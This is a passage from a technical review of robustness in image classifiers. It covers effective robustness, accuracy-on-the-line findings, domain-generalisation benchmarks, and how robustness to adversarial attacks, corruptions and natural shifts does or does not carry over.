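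The video frames show why both effective and relative robustness are needed. On the neighbouring frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained networks gained an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness. Those built on ResNet-50 gained an average of 4.3 points, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, meaning they were less accurate on these frames than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. This can happen because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and with it the accuracy expected on the frames. If the original ResNet-50 was on the line, the expected accuracy must have dropped by $4.3+8.5=12.8$ points. The networks recovered 4.3 of those points, for a net loss of 8.5. On YTBB-Robust, the net loss was only 0.7 points.

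Taori and colleagues conclude that existing techniques offer little or no benefit on natural shifts. This conclusion fits their seven original shifts better than it fits ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects that they added later. On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment combined with AugMix gained 11.2 points of effective robustness, and one adversarially trained network gained 22.7, with a relative robustness of 5.7. Networks trained on more data gained up to 29.1 points, although their data may have included renditions.

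### What synthetic tests predict

Collecting and labelling new pictures is expensive, so a synthetic test that predicted natural robustness would save a lot of work. For the non-standard networks, Taori and colleagues correlated effective robustness on each natural shift with effective robustness on 38 types of corruption and on four PGD attacks:

| Natural shift | Average of corruptions | Average of attacks |
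|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, neighbouring frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, neighbouring frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

They describe synthetic robustness as at most weakly predictive of natural robustness. That is fair for ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A but too strong for video, where robustness to attacks and robustness on neighbouring frames have a correlation of up to 0.84. This link makes sense because both tests measure whether a slight change alters the predicted label. Robustness to simulated fog, however, had a correlation of about −0.6 with robustness on neighbouring frames. Adversarial training probably explains much of this negative correlation, since it helped on the frames but, in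 Ford and colleagues' experiment, did badly in fog.

Training on a corruption may not help, even when results on it correlate with results on natural data. Changed brightness was among the best predictors for ImageNetV2, with a correlation of up to 0.56, but a ResNet-50 trained on changed brightness was 0.28 points below the line. *ODP Bench* (2025) compares methods that estimate a network's accuracy on unlabelled shifted data, and finds that most do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts.

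### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern outside ImageNet, using more than 3,000 models that ranged from deep networks to nearest-neighbour methods. They used the probit scale, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which has much the same shape as the logit. The line accounted for 99.5% of the variation on CIFAR-10.1, a remake of the CIFAR-10 test set, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years than the training images. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line.

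They also describe a simple setting in which the line has to appear. Two classes form round, normally distributed clouds in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$. A classifier with weights $\theta$ separates them with a flat boundary through the origin, and its accuracy satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)=\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}.$$

Now let the shift turn the centre $\mu$ into $a\mu+c\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation into $k\sigma$. Putting the new values into the same formula gives

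$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2)=\frac{a}{k}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)+\frac{c}{k\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so the last term is about $1/\sqrt d$ times $c/(k\sigma)$. Without that term, the equation describes a straight line with slope $a/k$. For $a=0.7$ and $k=1$, a classifier with 97.7% clean accuracy scores 91.9% after the shift, and one with 84.1% scores 75.8%.

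The last term can also move models off the line. An attacker chooses $\Delta$ after seeing $\theta$, so the term can be large, and accuracy under attack does not follow clean accuracy. Extra training data may contain information about $\Delta$ and raise a model above the line.

The linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original and shifted test sets also weakens when the shift changes the shape of the data distribution. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, a linear fit explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy. It explained 93% when they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images have.

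### WILDS, DomainBed and the choice of a model

WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications and predefined training and test sets. In its satellite task, FMoW, researchers train a network on images from 2002 to 2013, test it on images from 2016 to 2018, and report its accuracy in the region where it does worst. In iWildCam, the network identifies animals in images from camera traps that supplied no training data. In Camelyon17, it detects tumours in tissue slides from five hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies images for choosing among trained models, and the fifth supplies the test data.

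DomainBed brings together older and mostly smaller datasets, each divided into domains. PACS, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Testers train a model on all domains except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat for each domain.

Both benchmarks leave engineers to choose among versions of a network trained with different settings, and this choice can matter as much as the training method. Suppose three versions score 97%, 96% and 95% on held-back pictures from the training domains, and 70%, 78% and 74% on sketches. Someone who picks the version with the best score on the training domains reports 70% on sketches, while someone who picks by the sketch scores reports 78% without having improved the training. Researchers call the second method oracle selection because it uses test labels that nobody would have in practice.

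*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021), which introduced DomainBed, found that earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing which version of a model to evaluate. Ordinary training, carefully run under common rules, on average beat the best published results of methods designed for new domains. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that some earlier results may have relied on oracle selection, and recommends testing each trained model on several unseen domains. Because pretrained weights can leak information about the test data, it also suggests weights from self-supervised training, which uses no labels, as a good alternative.

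When accuracy on shifted data rises linearly with clean accuracy, the model with the highest clean accuracy should also do best on shifted data. Camelyon17 is an exception. Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new hospital, so clean accuracy gives developers little help in choosing among them.

### Which models draw the line

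Effective robustness also depends on the models used to fit the baseline. On iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line ($R^2$ = 0.88) from networks trained from scratch ($R^2$ = 0.54). A pretrained network may therefore look robust compared with one group but not the other. The comparison is even harder for models trained on web data, such as the vision-language models that kept over 90% of their accuracy under natural shifts in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022).

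Miller and colleagues point out that a model can get above the line by guessing. Take a ten-class task with the invented baseline from earlier, and a network that scores 90% on clean pictures and 81.4% on shifted ones. If it gives its own prediction half the time and a random label otherwise, it scores 50% and 45.7%. The baseline for 50% is 37.8%, so its effective robustness is about 8 points. Its relative robustness is −35.7 points, which shows that guessing made it worse on shifted pictures. Miller and colleagues add that nobody would want such a model, because guessing lowers both accuracies, and that they knew of no other models trained only on the original data that fell far from the clean linear trends.

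Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, raise a more serious objection, which is that the line can slope downwards. Suppose a network can read the shape of a sign correctly 85% of the time anywhere. The background alone gives the right answer for 95% of familiar pictures but only 10% of new ones. If the network follows the background for a random share $q$ of pictures and the shape for the rest, its accuracies in per cent are

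$$\text{acc}_1=85+10q,\qquad \text{acc}_2=85-75q.$$

Each point of clean accuracy that it gains from the background costs 7.5 points on the new pictures.

One study took networks that the makers of Camelyon17 had trained from ten random starting points, and retrained only the last layer for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every starting point, accuracy at the new hospital fell as clean accuracy rose. This inverse relationship was clearer in a second experiment, which trained 24 copies of the last layer together and pushed them to rely on different features.

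The slope disappeared when they instead put all ten starting points in one plot and kept only the networks retrained for ten passes. These networks formed a vertical line, with similar clean accuracies and very different shifted ones, as in an earlier large study that had reported no trade-off. Researchers who compare only finished networks could easily miss the trade-off. Still, clean accuracy varied little among the ordinarily trained networks, and the experiment used a single dataset, so it shows that trade-offs occur in real data but not how often.

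Wrong labels in the training data may be one reason that shifted accuracy sometimes falls as clean accuracy rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour partly predicted the label, then added wrong labels to the training set. Clean and shifted accuracy rose together when there were few wrong labels, but shifted accuracy fell as clean accuracy rose when there were many. They saw the same reversal in a satellite dataset with wrong labels, but not when they stopped training before the network had fitted all of those labels.

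### When a clean line is a bad sign

Radiographs of collapsed lungs often show a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses this example to explain how a network can learn a false cue. A network that relies on the tube does well at any hospital that uses tubes, but may miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Testing it at a second hospital wouldn't reveal the fault if tubes were as common there.

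Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, treat accuracy on the line, a strong correlation between models' accuracy on the original and shifted data, as a possible defect of the benchmark. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on false cues, and show that the correlation disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show the correlation, so in their view these datasets don't test for false cues. They recommend looking for events, such as a pandemic, that break the usual link between cue and label.

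Even a dataset with a clean line can contain many pictures on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and had an optimiser search the shifted test data for such subsets. Across models, they measured the correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data:

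| Dataset | All shifted data | Selected subset | Size of subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | 0.86 | −0.60 | 55,000 of 71,433 |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 0.89 | −0.77 | 1,000 of 6,122 |

A subset containing 77% of the radiographs can show the opposite of the overall trend. Suppose model A, which has the higher clean accuracy, scores 70% on the subset and 90% on the rest, while model B scores 72% and 70%. A is still more accurate overall, by 74.6% to 71.5%. The example also shows that a strongly negative correlation can go with a small difference in accuracy, here two points on the subset.

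An optimiser that searches for a negative correlation will tend to find one, so the result needs checking. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlations on others. The negative correlation was weaker but still present when the two groups came from different families of network. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The pictures that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the method wasn't just selecting difficult or mislabelled pictures. The size of the effect varied a great deal, and in PACS the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held only 6% of the pictures. In the preprint, they called the clean line "often" an artefact of averaging, but in the published version they claim only that it can be one.

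It is harder to tell what the subsets have in common. In the selected radiographs, 68% of patients had certain conditions of the lining around the lungs, compared with 61% in the full set. For the other image collections, descriptions generated by language models revealed no consistent shared feature. Engineers can't easily remove the cue without knowing what it is.

One can also argue that a cue isn't false if it helps across a whole new dataset. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that it still harms the people in the subset. Average accuracy probably matters more to someone choosing a network to sort holiday photographs. A hospital has more reason to look at the subset, because a network that relies on chest tubes is least reliable for patients who need a tube but don't have one yet.

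## Does robustness of one kind carry over to another?

If robustness were a single property, training a network to withstand attacks should also help it handle data from snowy weather or a new country. Some researchers test this by training a network against one kind of change and measuring it on another. Others check whether, across many trained networks, the ones that do well on one test also do well on the other. These comparisons take little compute but are easy to misread, because a network with high clean accuracy tends to score well on every test.

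### From attacks to corruptions

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained ResNet-18 networks to classify ImageNet pictures as birds, dogs, insects, primates or fish. They trained one network normally and others with adversarial examples added to the training data. They tested each network on ten common perturbations and divided its accuracy on the perturbed pictures by its accuracy on clean ones. The mean ratio was 0.85 for both the normally trained network and the one trained on PGD attacks, so they concluded that adversarial robustness and robustness to common perturbations are independent.

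The scores for single changes don't support that conclusion:

| Change | Ordinary training | Trained on PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Loss of contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Shifted position | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Adversarial training had large effects, but they cancelled out in the mean. The mean also depends on which changes are included. Laugros and colleagues used only one type of noise and one of blur, because training a network on one type also made it robust to the others of the same kind. If the two other noises and three other blurs in ImageNet-C behaved like the two in the table, including them would make the means 0.88 for the PGD-trained network and 0.83 for the ordinary one. The results for the same two networks would then look like evidence that robustness does carry over.

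Ford and colleagues had seen a similar split on CIFAR-10, with gains on noise and losses on fog. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain it by frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes across a picture, such as a sky that gets lighter towards the horizon, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next, such as fine texture. Fog and loss of contrast mainly alter low frequencies. Noise affects all frequencies equally, so it has far more high-frequency content than a natural picture, and blur removes fine detail. According to Yin and colleagues, adversarial training and training on noise both push a network to ignore fine detail and rely on the broad pattern. This makes it more robust to noise and blur but less robust to fog and loss of contrast.

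One test used noise of a fixed size, limited to certain frequencies. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either the adversarially trained network or the noise-trained one. With high-frequency noise, the ordinary network did much worse than the other two.

Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on how one adds up the results. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, it raised average accuracy from 77% to 81%, but it also worsened the mean corruption error from 100% to 108%, with the ordinary network as the reference. Two of the corruptions show why:

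| Corruption | Error, ordinary | Error, adversarial | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 43.2% | 19.8% | 0.46 |
| Brightness | 5.1% | 13.0% | 2.55 |

The 23-point gain on glass blur affects average accuracy about three times as much as the 8-point loss on brightness does, but it affects the mean corruption error only about a third as much.

Frequency doesn't fully explain whether robustness carries over. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequency content as fog, and its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images are concentrated in the low ones. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training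 method and architecture, so the pattern on CIFAR-10 may not hold elsewhere.

More varied training data avoided most of the trade-off between corruptions. A model trained with AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations tuned for clean accuracy, reached an average accuracy of 86% and a mean corruption error of 64%. Accuracy improved on every corruption but one, even though Yin and colleagues had removed the brightness and contrast transformations.

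Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) obtained results more favourable to adversarial training in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*. They first tested whether networks rely on patterns that are too faint for people to interpret and that a tiny change can reverse. They altered each training image slightly until a network gave it a randomly chosen label, attached that label to the image, and trained a new network on the results. To a doctor, this training set would look like the original images with wrong labels. Yet the new network classified 59% of unaltered tissue images correctly, against 11% for guessing, so the faint patterns carry information about the correct label.

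Adversarial training discourages a network from using these patterns. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over the classes:

| Images | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial | Corrupted, ordinary | Corrupted, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.6 | 76.1 | 24.9 | 45.8 |
| Retinal scans | 82.9 | 72.6 | 27.7 | 60.9 |

Adversarial training gave the best results on corrupted images in four of the five datasets, all except the chest radiographs for pneumonia. These gains are much larger than those on CIFAR-10, but they are averages over many corruptions, so performance may have dropped on some of them. Mouton and colleagues also point out that they used only one type of network, small images and artificial corruptions. They didn't train any network on the corruptions, which might have narrowed the gap with less computation.

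### From corruptions to attacks

Training on corruptions gave almost no protection against attacks. Laugros and colleagues trained a network on all ten corruptions, and its mean score on them was 0.97. Under white-box PGD attacks, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.00 for the ordinary network and 0.42 for the one trained on such attacks.

Training on random changes to pictures gives little protection against small attacks. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the decision boundary as close to a picture in only a few directions. Random changes almost never point in those directions, so training on them does little to move the boundary there. Randomised smoothing does turn robustness to noise into protection against small attacks, but it changes the classifier as well as the training.

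### From one attack to another

Robustness to one attack can also conflict with robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for a simple task with one strong feature and many weak ones. For example, the strong feature might be +1 for a Stop sign and −1 for a Speed Limit 45 sign, but flipped in 5% of pictures. Each of 10,000 weak features is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.02 for Stop or −0.02 for Speed Limit 45. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but their sum gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

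An attacker with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.04 can shift every weak feature by 0.04, which changes their average from +0.02 to −0.02. A classifier that uses their sum is then right only 2.3% of the time, while one that uses the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy, because that feature only drops from +1 to +0.96. An attacker with an $L_1$ limit of 2 can change the strong feature from +1 to −1, which reduces the second classifier's accuracy to zero. The first classifier is barely affected, because its sum of about 200 changes by at most 2.

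Using a more complicated classifier doesn't remove the conflict. Stop signs with reversed weak features have the same distribution as Speed Limit 45 signs with a reversed strong feature. The classifier can't distinguish the two groups, so any accuracy it gains on one group is lost on the other. Its robust accuracies against the two attackers therefore average at most 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

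Real pictures are less extreme. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh measured accuracy when the attacker could pick whichever of two attacks worked on each picture:

| Training | $L_\infty$ attack alone | Choice of $L_\infty$ or $L_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Against $L_\infty$ | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| Against $L_1$ | 53.4% | 53.1% |

Robustness to $L_1$ attacks carried over to $L_\infty$ attacks much better than the reverse. When the attacker could use either attack, training on the stronger one for each image raised accuracy to 61.1%. Without a conflict between the two kinds of robustness, accuracy could have reached 66.2%, the $L_1$-trained network's accuracy against $L_1$ attacks alone. The conflict therefore lowered accuracy by about five points in this experiment.

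Robustness to $L_\infty$ attacks carried over poorly to small rotations and shifts of position. The $L_\infty$-trained network classified only 8.7% of images correctly when the attacker could choose either type of attack, and a network trained on rotations and shifts scored 0% against $L_\infty$ attacks. Training on both types raised accuracy to 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one. The network was weaker against a mixture, with accuracy falling to 56.0% when the attacker combined a smaller rotation with a smaller $L_\infty$ change.

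Robustness can also seem to carry over because the test is flawed. On MNIST's handwritten digits, networks trained against $L_\infty$ attacks learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Since most pixels in these images are black, this blocks small changes everywhere. It also removes the gradient PGD needs to find the larger changes to single pixels that $L_1$ and $L_2$ limits allow. The networks therefore seemed to withstand $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks too, until Tramèr and Boneh used attacks that don't need gradients. Even networks trained against all three norms reached only about 50% robust accuracy.

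### From attacks to natural shifts

Adversarial training may also change which cues a network uses. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analyse a linear model that multiplies each feature in $X$ by a weight in $\theta$ and adds up the results to predict a number $Y$. For an attacker with a limit of $\epsilon$ in the $L_p$ norm, the worst squared error is

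$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

How far an attacker can shift a linear model's output depends on the size of the model's weights, measured in a different norm from the attack. If a sign's shape and background always agree in the training data, the model can put a weight of 1 on the shape, or 0.5 on each, and predict equally well on that data.

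| Attack | Relevant size of the weights | Shape only | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| $L_2$ | Square root of the sum of squares | 1 | 0.71 |
| $L_\infty$ | Sum of the weights | 1 | 1 |

Using the background weakens $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks, because the attacker has to divide a limited budget between two features. An $L_\infty$ attacker can change both features by the full amount, so using the background doesn't help unless that feature has larger values than the shape. If its values are three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on the background contributes as much to the output as a weight of 1 on the shape, and a perturbation of the same size has a third of the effect. Whenever using the background protects the model from attacks, it also makes the model less accurate on signs in front of unfamiliar backgrounds.

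Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, half trained against $L_2$ attacks and half against $L_\infty$ attacks. They used ImageNet-9, a dataset of objects pasted onto new backgrounds, to measure how much accuracy fell when backgrounds from the object's own class were replaced with random ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and one trained against large $L_2$ attacks lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten $L_2$-trained networks lost more than their ordinary counterparts, but only five of the ten $L_\infty$-trained ones did. In Waterbirds, where land birds usually appear over land and water birds over water, all ten $L_2$-trained networks and six of the $L_\infty$-trained ones had a larger accuracy drop on unusual backgrounds than their ordinary counterparts. These results are good evidence that $L_2$ training makes networks less robust to background changes,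 but only weak evidence that $L_\infty$ training does.

On ObjectNet, whose photographs show household objects in unusual places and positions, adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy than ordinary ones did. On ImageNet-C, all the networks kept about the same share. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to backgrounds, since ImageNet-C leaves the link between object and background intact. However, part of the loss on ObjectNet may come from lower accuracy in general. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and on the straight lines that Taori and colleagues fitted, less accurate networks keep a smaller share anyway. On the invented line used earlier, an ordinary network with 80% clean accuracy keeps 85% of it, while one with 50% keeps only 76%.

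A false cue in the training data can make a network harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures so that colour partly predicted the class. Networks trained on a stronger link between colour and class were more accurate under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same link.

Croce and colleagues report a more favourable pattern among the CIFAR-10 networks in RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy were also more accurate on corrupted images, on the remade test set CIFAR-10.1, and on CINIC-10, whose images come from a different source. But these networks often also had higher clean accuracy, which could produce the same correlation. The comparison is more useful for choosing between adversarially trained networks than for judging whether adversarial training helps.

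Making a network robust to attacks can also make it worse at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Croce and colleagues used low confidence as a sign that a picture belonged to none of the classes a network was trained on, and tested this with pictures of other objects, house numbers and textures. Networks trained against $L_\infty$ attacks detected such pictures less well than ordinary networks, while those trained against $L_2$ attacks did about as well. A network trained both to resist attacks and to detect unfamiliar pictures did better than ordinary ones, so the two aims are compatible.

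### Attacks on shifted pictures

An attacker can also alter a picture that already comes from a new distribution, such as a photograph of a foreign sign. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests this case with 23 shifted datasets, and adds six types of attack that the networks' designers hadn't prepared for. Robustness generalised poorly to the shifted data, but networks with higher robust accuracy on the original pictures also had higher robust accuracy on the shifted ones, a trend that Li and colleagues describe as almost perfectly linear across 706 networks. Croce and colleagues had found a similar correlation, but they tested only 39 networks, of two related designs, on three shifts.

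The ranking of networks by robust accuracy thus carries over to shifted data much better than the accuracy itself. If two networks have robust accuracies of 70% and 60% on the original distribution, and the linear fit predicts 45% and 37% on shifted data, a carmaker can still choose the better network but can't promise 70% on shifted data. The fit also suggests that current methods improve robustness on shifted data mainly by improving it on the original distribution, and *OODRobustBench* calls for new approaches that do better than the fit predicts.

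### From simulated corruptions to real changes

Taori and colleagues concluded that success on synthetic tests says little about natural shifts. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, dispute this with four new datasets. One is ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys and other renditions. Another contains shop fronts from Google Street View, labelled by type of business. They trained ResNet-50 networks with several kinds of altered pictures, including those from DeepAugment, which passes each picture through an image-processing network with randomly distorted weights. The figures are error rates in per cent:

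| Training | ImageNet-R | Shop fronts, North America | Shop fronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 62.1 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
| AugMix | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 |

The shop-front networks were trained only on North American pictures. Pictures from an older camera or an earlier year raised their error by less than two percentage points, but pictures from France roughly doubled it, and no training method helped much. Hendrycks and colleagues point to differences in building architecture and shop design. The methods also helped little on a third dataset, photographs of clothes that vary in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment is hidden. By contrast, every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on 1,000 naturally blurred photographs.

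These results refute the claim that training on altered pictures never helps with natural shifts. They fit a narrower claim, that it helps when the natural shift, like the alterations, changes texture or fine detail. The changes in a French shop front or a redrawn Austrian truck sign are larger in scale.

Adversarial training also gave inconsistent results on ImageNet-R. The $L_\infty$-trained network in this study had an error rate of 68.6%, 4.7 points higher than the ordinary network's. But Taori and colleagues had found that another adversarially trained network was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

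A better choice of corruptions can make synthetic tests more informative. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, such as blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. They put two corruptions in the same group if training on either had similar effects on the others. They then generated 1,000 random benchmarks of each size and composition, and measured how well the accuracy loss on each benchmark tracked the loss on five natural test sets across 21 networks.

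Six corruptions from two groups gave an average correlation of 0.67, while one from each of the six groups gave 0.72. Three from each group gave 0.75, compared with 0.70 for ImageNet-C. The improvement over ImageNet-C was largest for renditions, from 0.57 to 0.71. For ImageNetV2, the remake of the original test set, ImageNet-C had the higher correlation, 0.86 against 0.79.

Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25 between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNetV2. Their result probably differs from that of Laugros and colleagues mainly because the two studies measured robustness differently. Taori and colleagues used effective robustness, which removes the influence of clean accuracy, while Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, which tends to be smaller for more accurate networks on both kinds of test. Laugros and colleagues write that they checked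 that clean accuracies were comparable, but their networks range from a small ResNet-18 to a large network trained on images from the web. Their correlations help predict how much accuracy a network will lose, but are weaker evidence that robustness itself carries over.

### The results by direction

| Training or selection for | Tested on | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Noise and blur | Helps | In Laugros and colleagues (2019), the score in noise rose from 0.81 to 0.95 |
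| Attacks | Fog, contrast, brightness | Harms | In Yin and colleagues, accuracy in fog fell from 90% to 73% |
| Attacks | Corrupted medical images, on average | Helps | Four of five datasets in Mouton and colleagues |
| Corruptions | Attacks | No effect | In Laugros and colleagues (2019), the score under PGD was 0.01, against 0.00 |
| One type of attack | Another type | Mixed | In Tramèr and Boneh, $L_1$ training helped against $L_\infty$ attacks more than the reverse |
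| Attacks | Objects on misleading backgrounds | Harms for $L_2$, mixed for $L_\infty$ | Background tests by Moayeri and colleagues |
| Attacks | Paintings and other renditions | Mixed | A loss of 4.7 points in Hendrycks and colleagues, a gain of 5.7 in Taori and colleagues |
| Attacks | Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Harms for $L_\infty$, no effect for $L_2$ | Leaderboard networks of Croce and colleagues |
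| Attacks | Attacks on shifted pictures | Helps, at a lower level | Linear trend across 706 networks in Li and colleagues |
| Simulated corruptions | Real blur, renditions | Helps | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Simulated corruptions | Shop fronts in a new country, clothing | No effect | Hendrycks and colleagues |

The results in the table fit neither a single underlying property, which would produce "helps" in every row, nor complete independence, which would produce "no effect" in every row. Several results also depend on the details of the experiments. The background gap in Moayeri and colleagues' tests grew almost steadily with the size of the attacks used in training. Tramèr and Boneh limited their $L_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10 to 4/255, half of RobustBench's limit, so combining defences could reduce robustness by a different amount at the usual limit. Most of the training experiments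 used ResNets or close relatives, so it is unclear how far the results apply to transformers.

### Experiments that could settle the open cases

The ObjectNet result could reflect reliance on backgrounds or lower accuracy in general. To distinguish the two, researchers could train ordinary networks on fewer pictures until their clean accuracy matches that of adversarially trained ones, then test both on photographs of the same objects in usual and unusual places. If the adversarially trained networks still lose more accuracy in the unusual places, backgrounds are the likely cause. If the losses are equal, lower clean accuracy is enough to explain the earlier result.

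To explain the mixed results on renditions and across norms, researchers would have to vary the norm, attack size and architecture separately, repeat the training several times for each combination, and publish the score for every type of change as well as the average. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) moves toward this by testing networks fine-tuned for new tasks, both under attack and on familiar objects in new settings or styles. To check the medical result, researchers would need images from hospitals and scanners that supplied no training data, and a comparison with networks trained on simulated corruptions.

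No experiment in the grid trains networks on naturally varied pictures and then tests them against attacks. Street signs would suit such a test because Zhao and colleagues have already trained networks on signs from many countries. Running AutoAttack on those networks, and on others trained on the same number of signs from a single country, would show whether variety in the training data also protects against attacks.

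## Can the results be put on one scale?

A buyer comparing two networks would like a single score for each, but these tests produce several scores in different units. Accuracy under attack is an upper estimate of worst-case accuracy, mean corruption error (mCE) is an average of ratios to AlexNet's errors, and effective robustness is a distance from a fitted line.

Suppose a network has an accuracy under attack of 45%, an mCE of 60% and an effective robustness of 3 points. Subtracting the mCE from 100%, so that higher is better on all three measures, gives 40, and the mean of 45, 40 and 3 is about 29. Using ResNet-50 instead of AlexNet as the reference raises the mCE to roughly 78% and lowers the mean to about 23, although the network is the same.

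### Three networks in two orders

Using plain accuracy for every test removes the need for a reference network or a fitted line, but it doesn't determine how the networks rank. The three networks below are invented, and all figures are percentages.

| Network | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | Share of clean accuracy kept under corruption | Mean of the three accuracies | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
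| A | 82 | 60 | 0 | 73.2 | 47.3 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 56 | 45 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 45 |
| C | 76 | 58 | 10 | 76.3 | 48.0 | 10 |

The networks rank A, C, B by accuracy on corrupted pictures, but B, C, A by the share of clean accuracy that each one keeps. The first ranking, like mCE, suits a buyer who wants correct labels, while the second, like relative mCE, suits a researcher looking for ways to reduce the accuracy lost to corruption.

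B has the highest mean, but only because accuracy under attack gets a third of the weight. If the remaining weight is split equally between clean and corrupted accuracy, A leads whenever attacks count for less than about 15%, and C doesn't lead at any weight. B also has the highest minimum, and the minimum depends only on accuracy under attack. B's accuracy on corrupted pictures could fall from 56% to 46% without changing its minimum. The lowest figure will usually be the one for attacks, because an attack searches for the worst case.

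Uncertainty in that figure also makes both summaries uncertain. If a stronger attack cuts B's accuracy to 5%, B's mean falls to 43.7% and C comes first on both the mean and the minimum.

### Formulas that change in copying

Scores with the same name aren't always the same score. In their review, Drenkow and colleagues print mCE as

$$\sum_{c}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\frac{E^c_s}{E^c_{\text{AlexNet},s}},$$

where $E^c_s$ is the network's error under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. This is a sum, so over 15 corruptions and five severities AlexNet itself would score 75 instead of 1. That changes only the scale. The formula also divides at each severity separately, while Hendrycks and Dietterich combine the severities before dividing, and this can change the ranking. Here is an invented case with one corruption and two severities, in per cent:

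| Network | Mild error | Severe error | Combined, then divided | Divided, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| X | 10 | 60 | 58.3 | 50.0 |
| Y | 22 | 46 | 56.7 | 56.3 |

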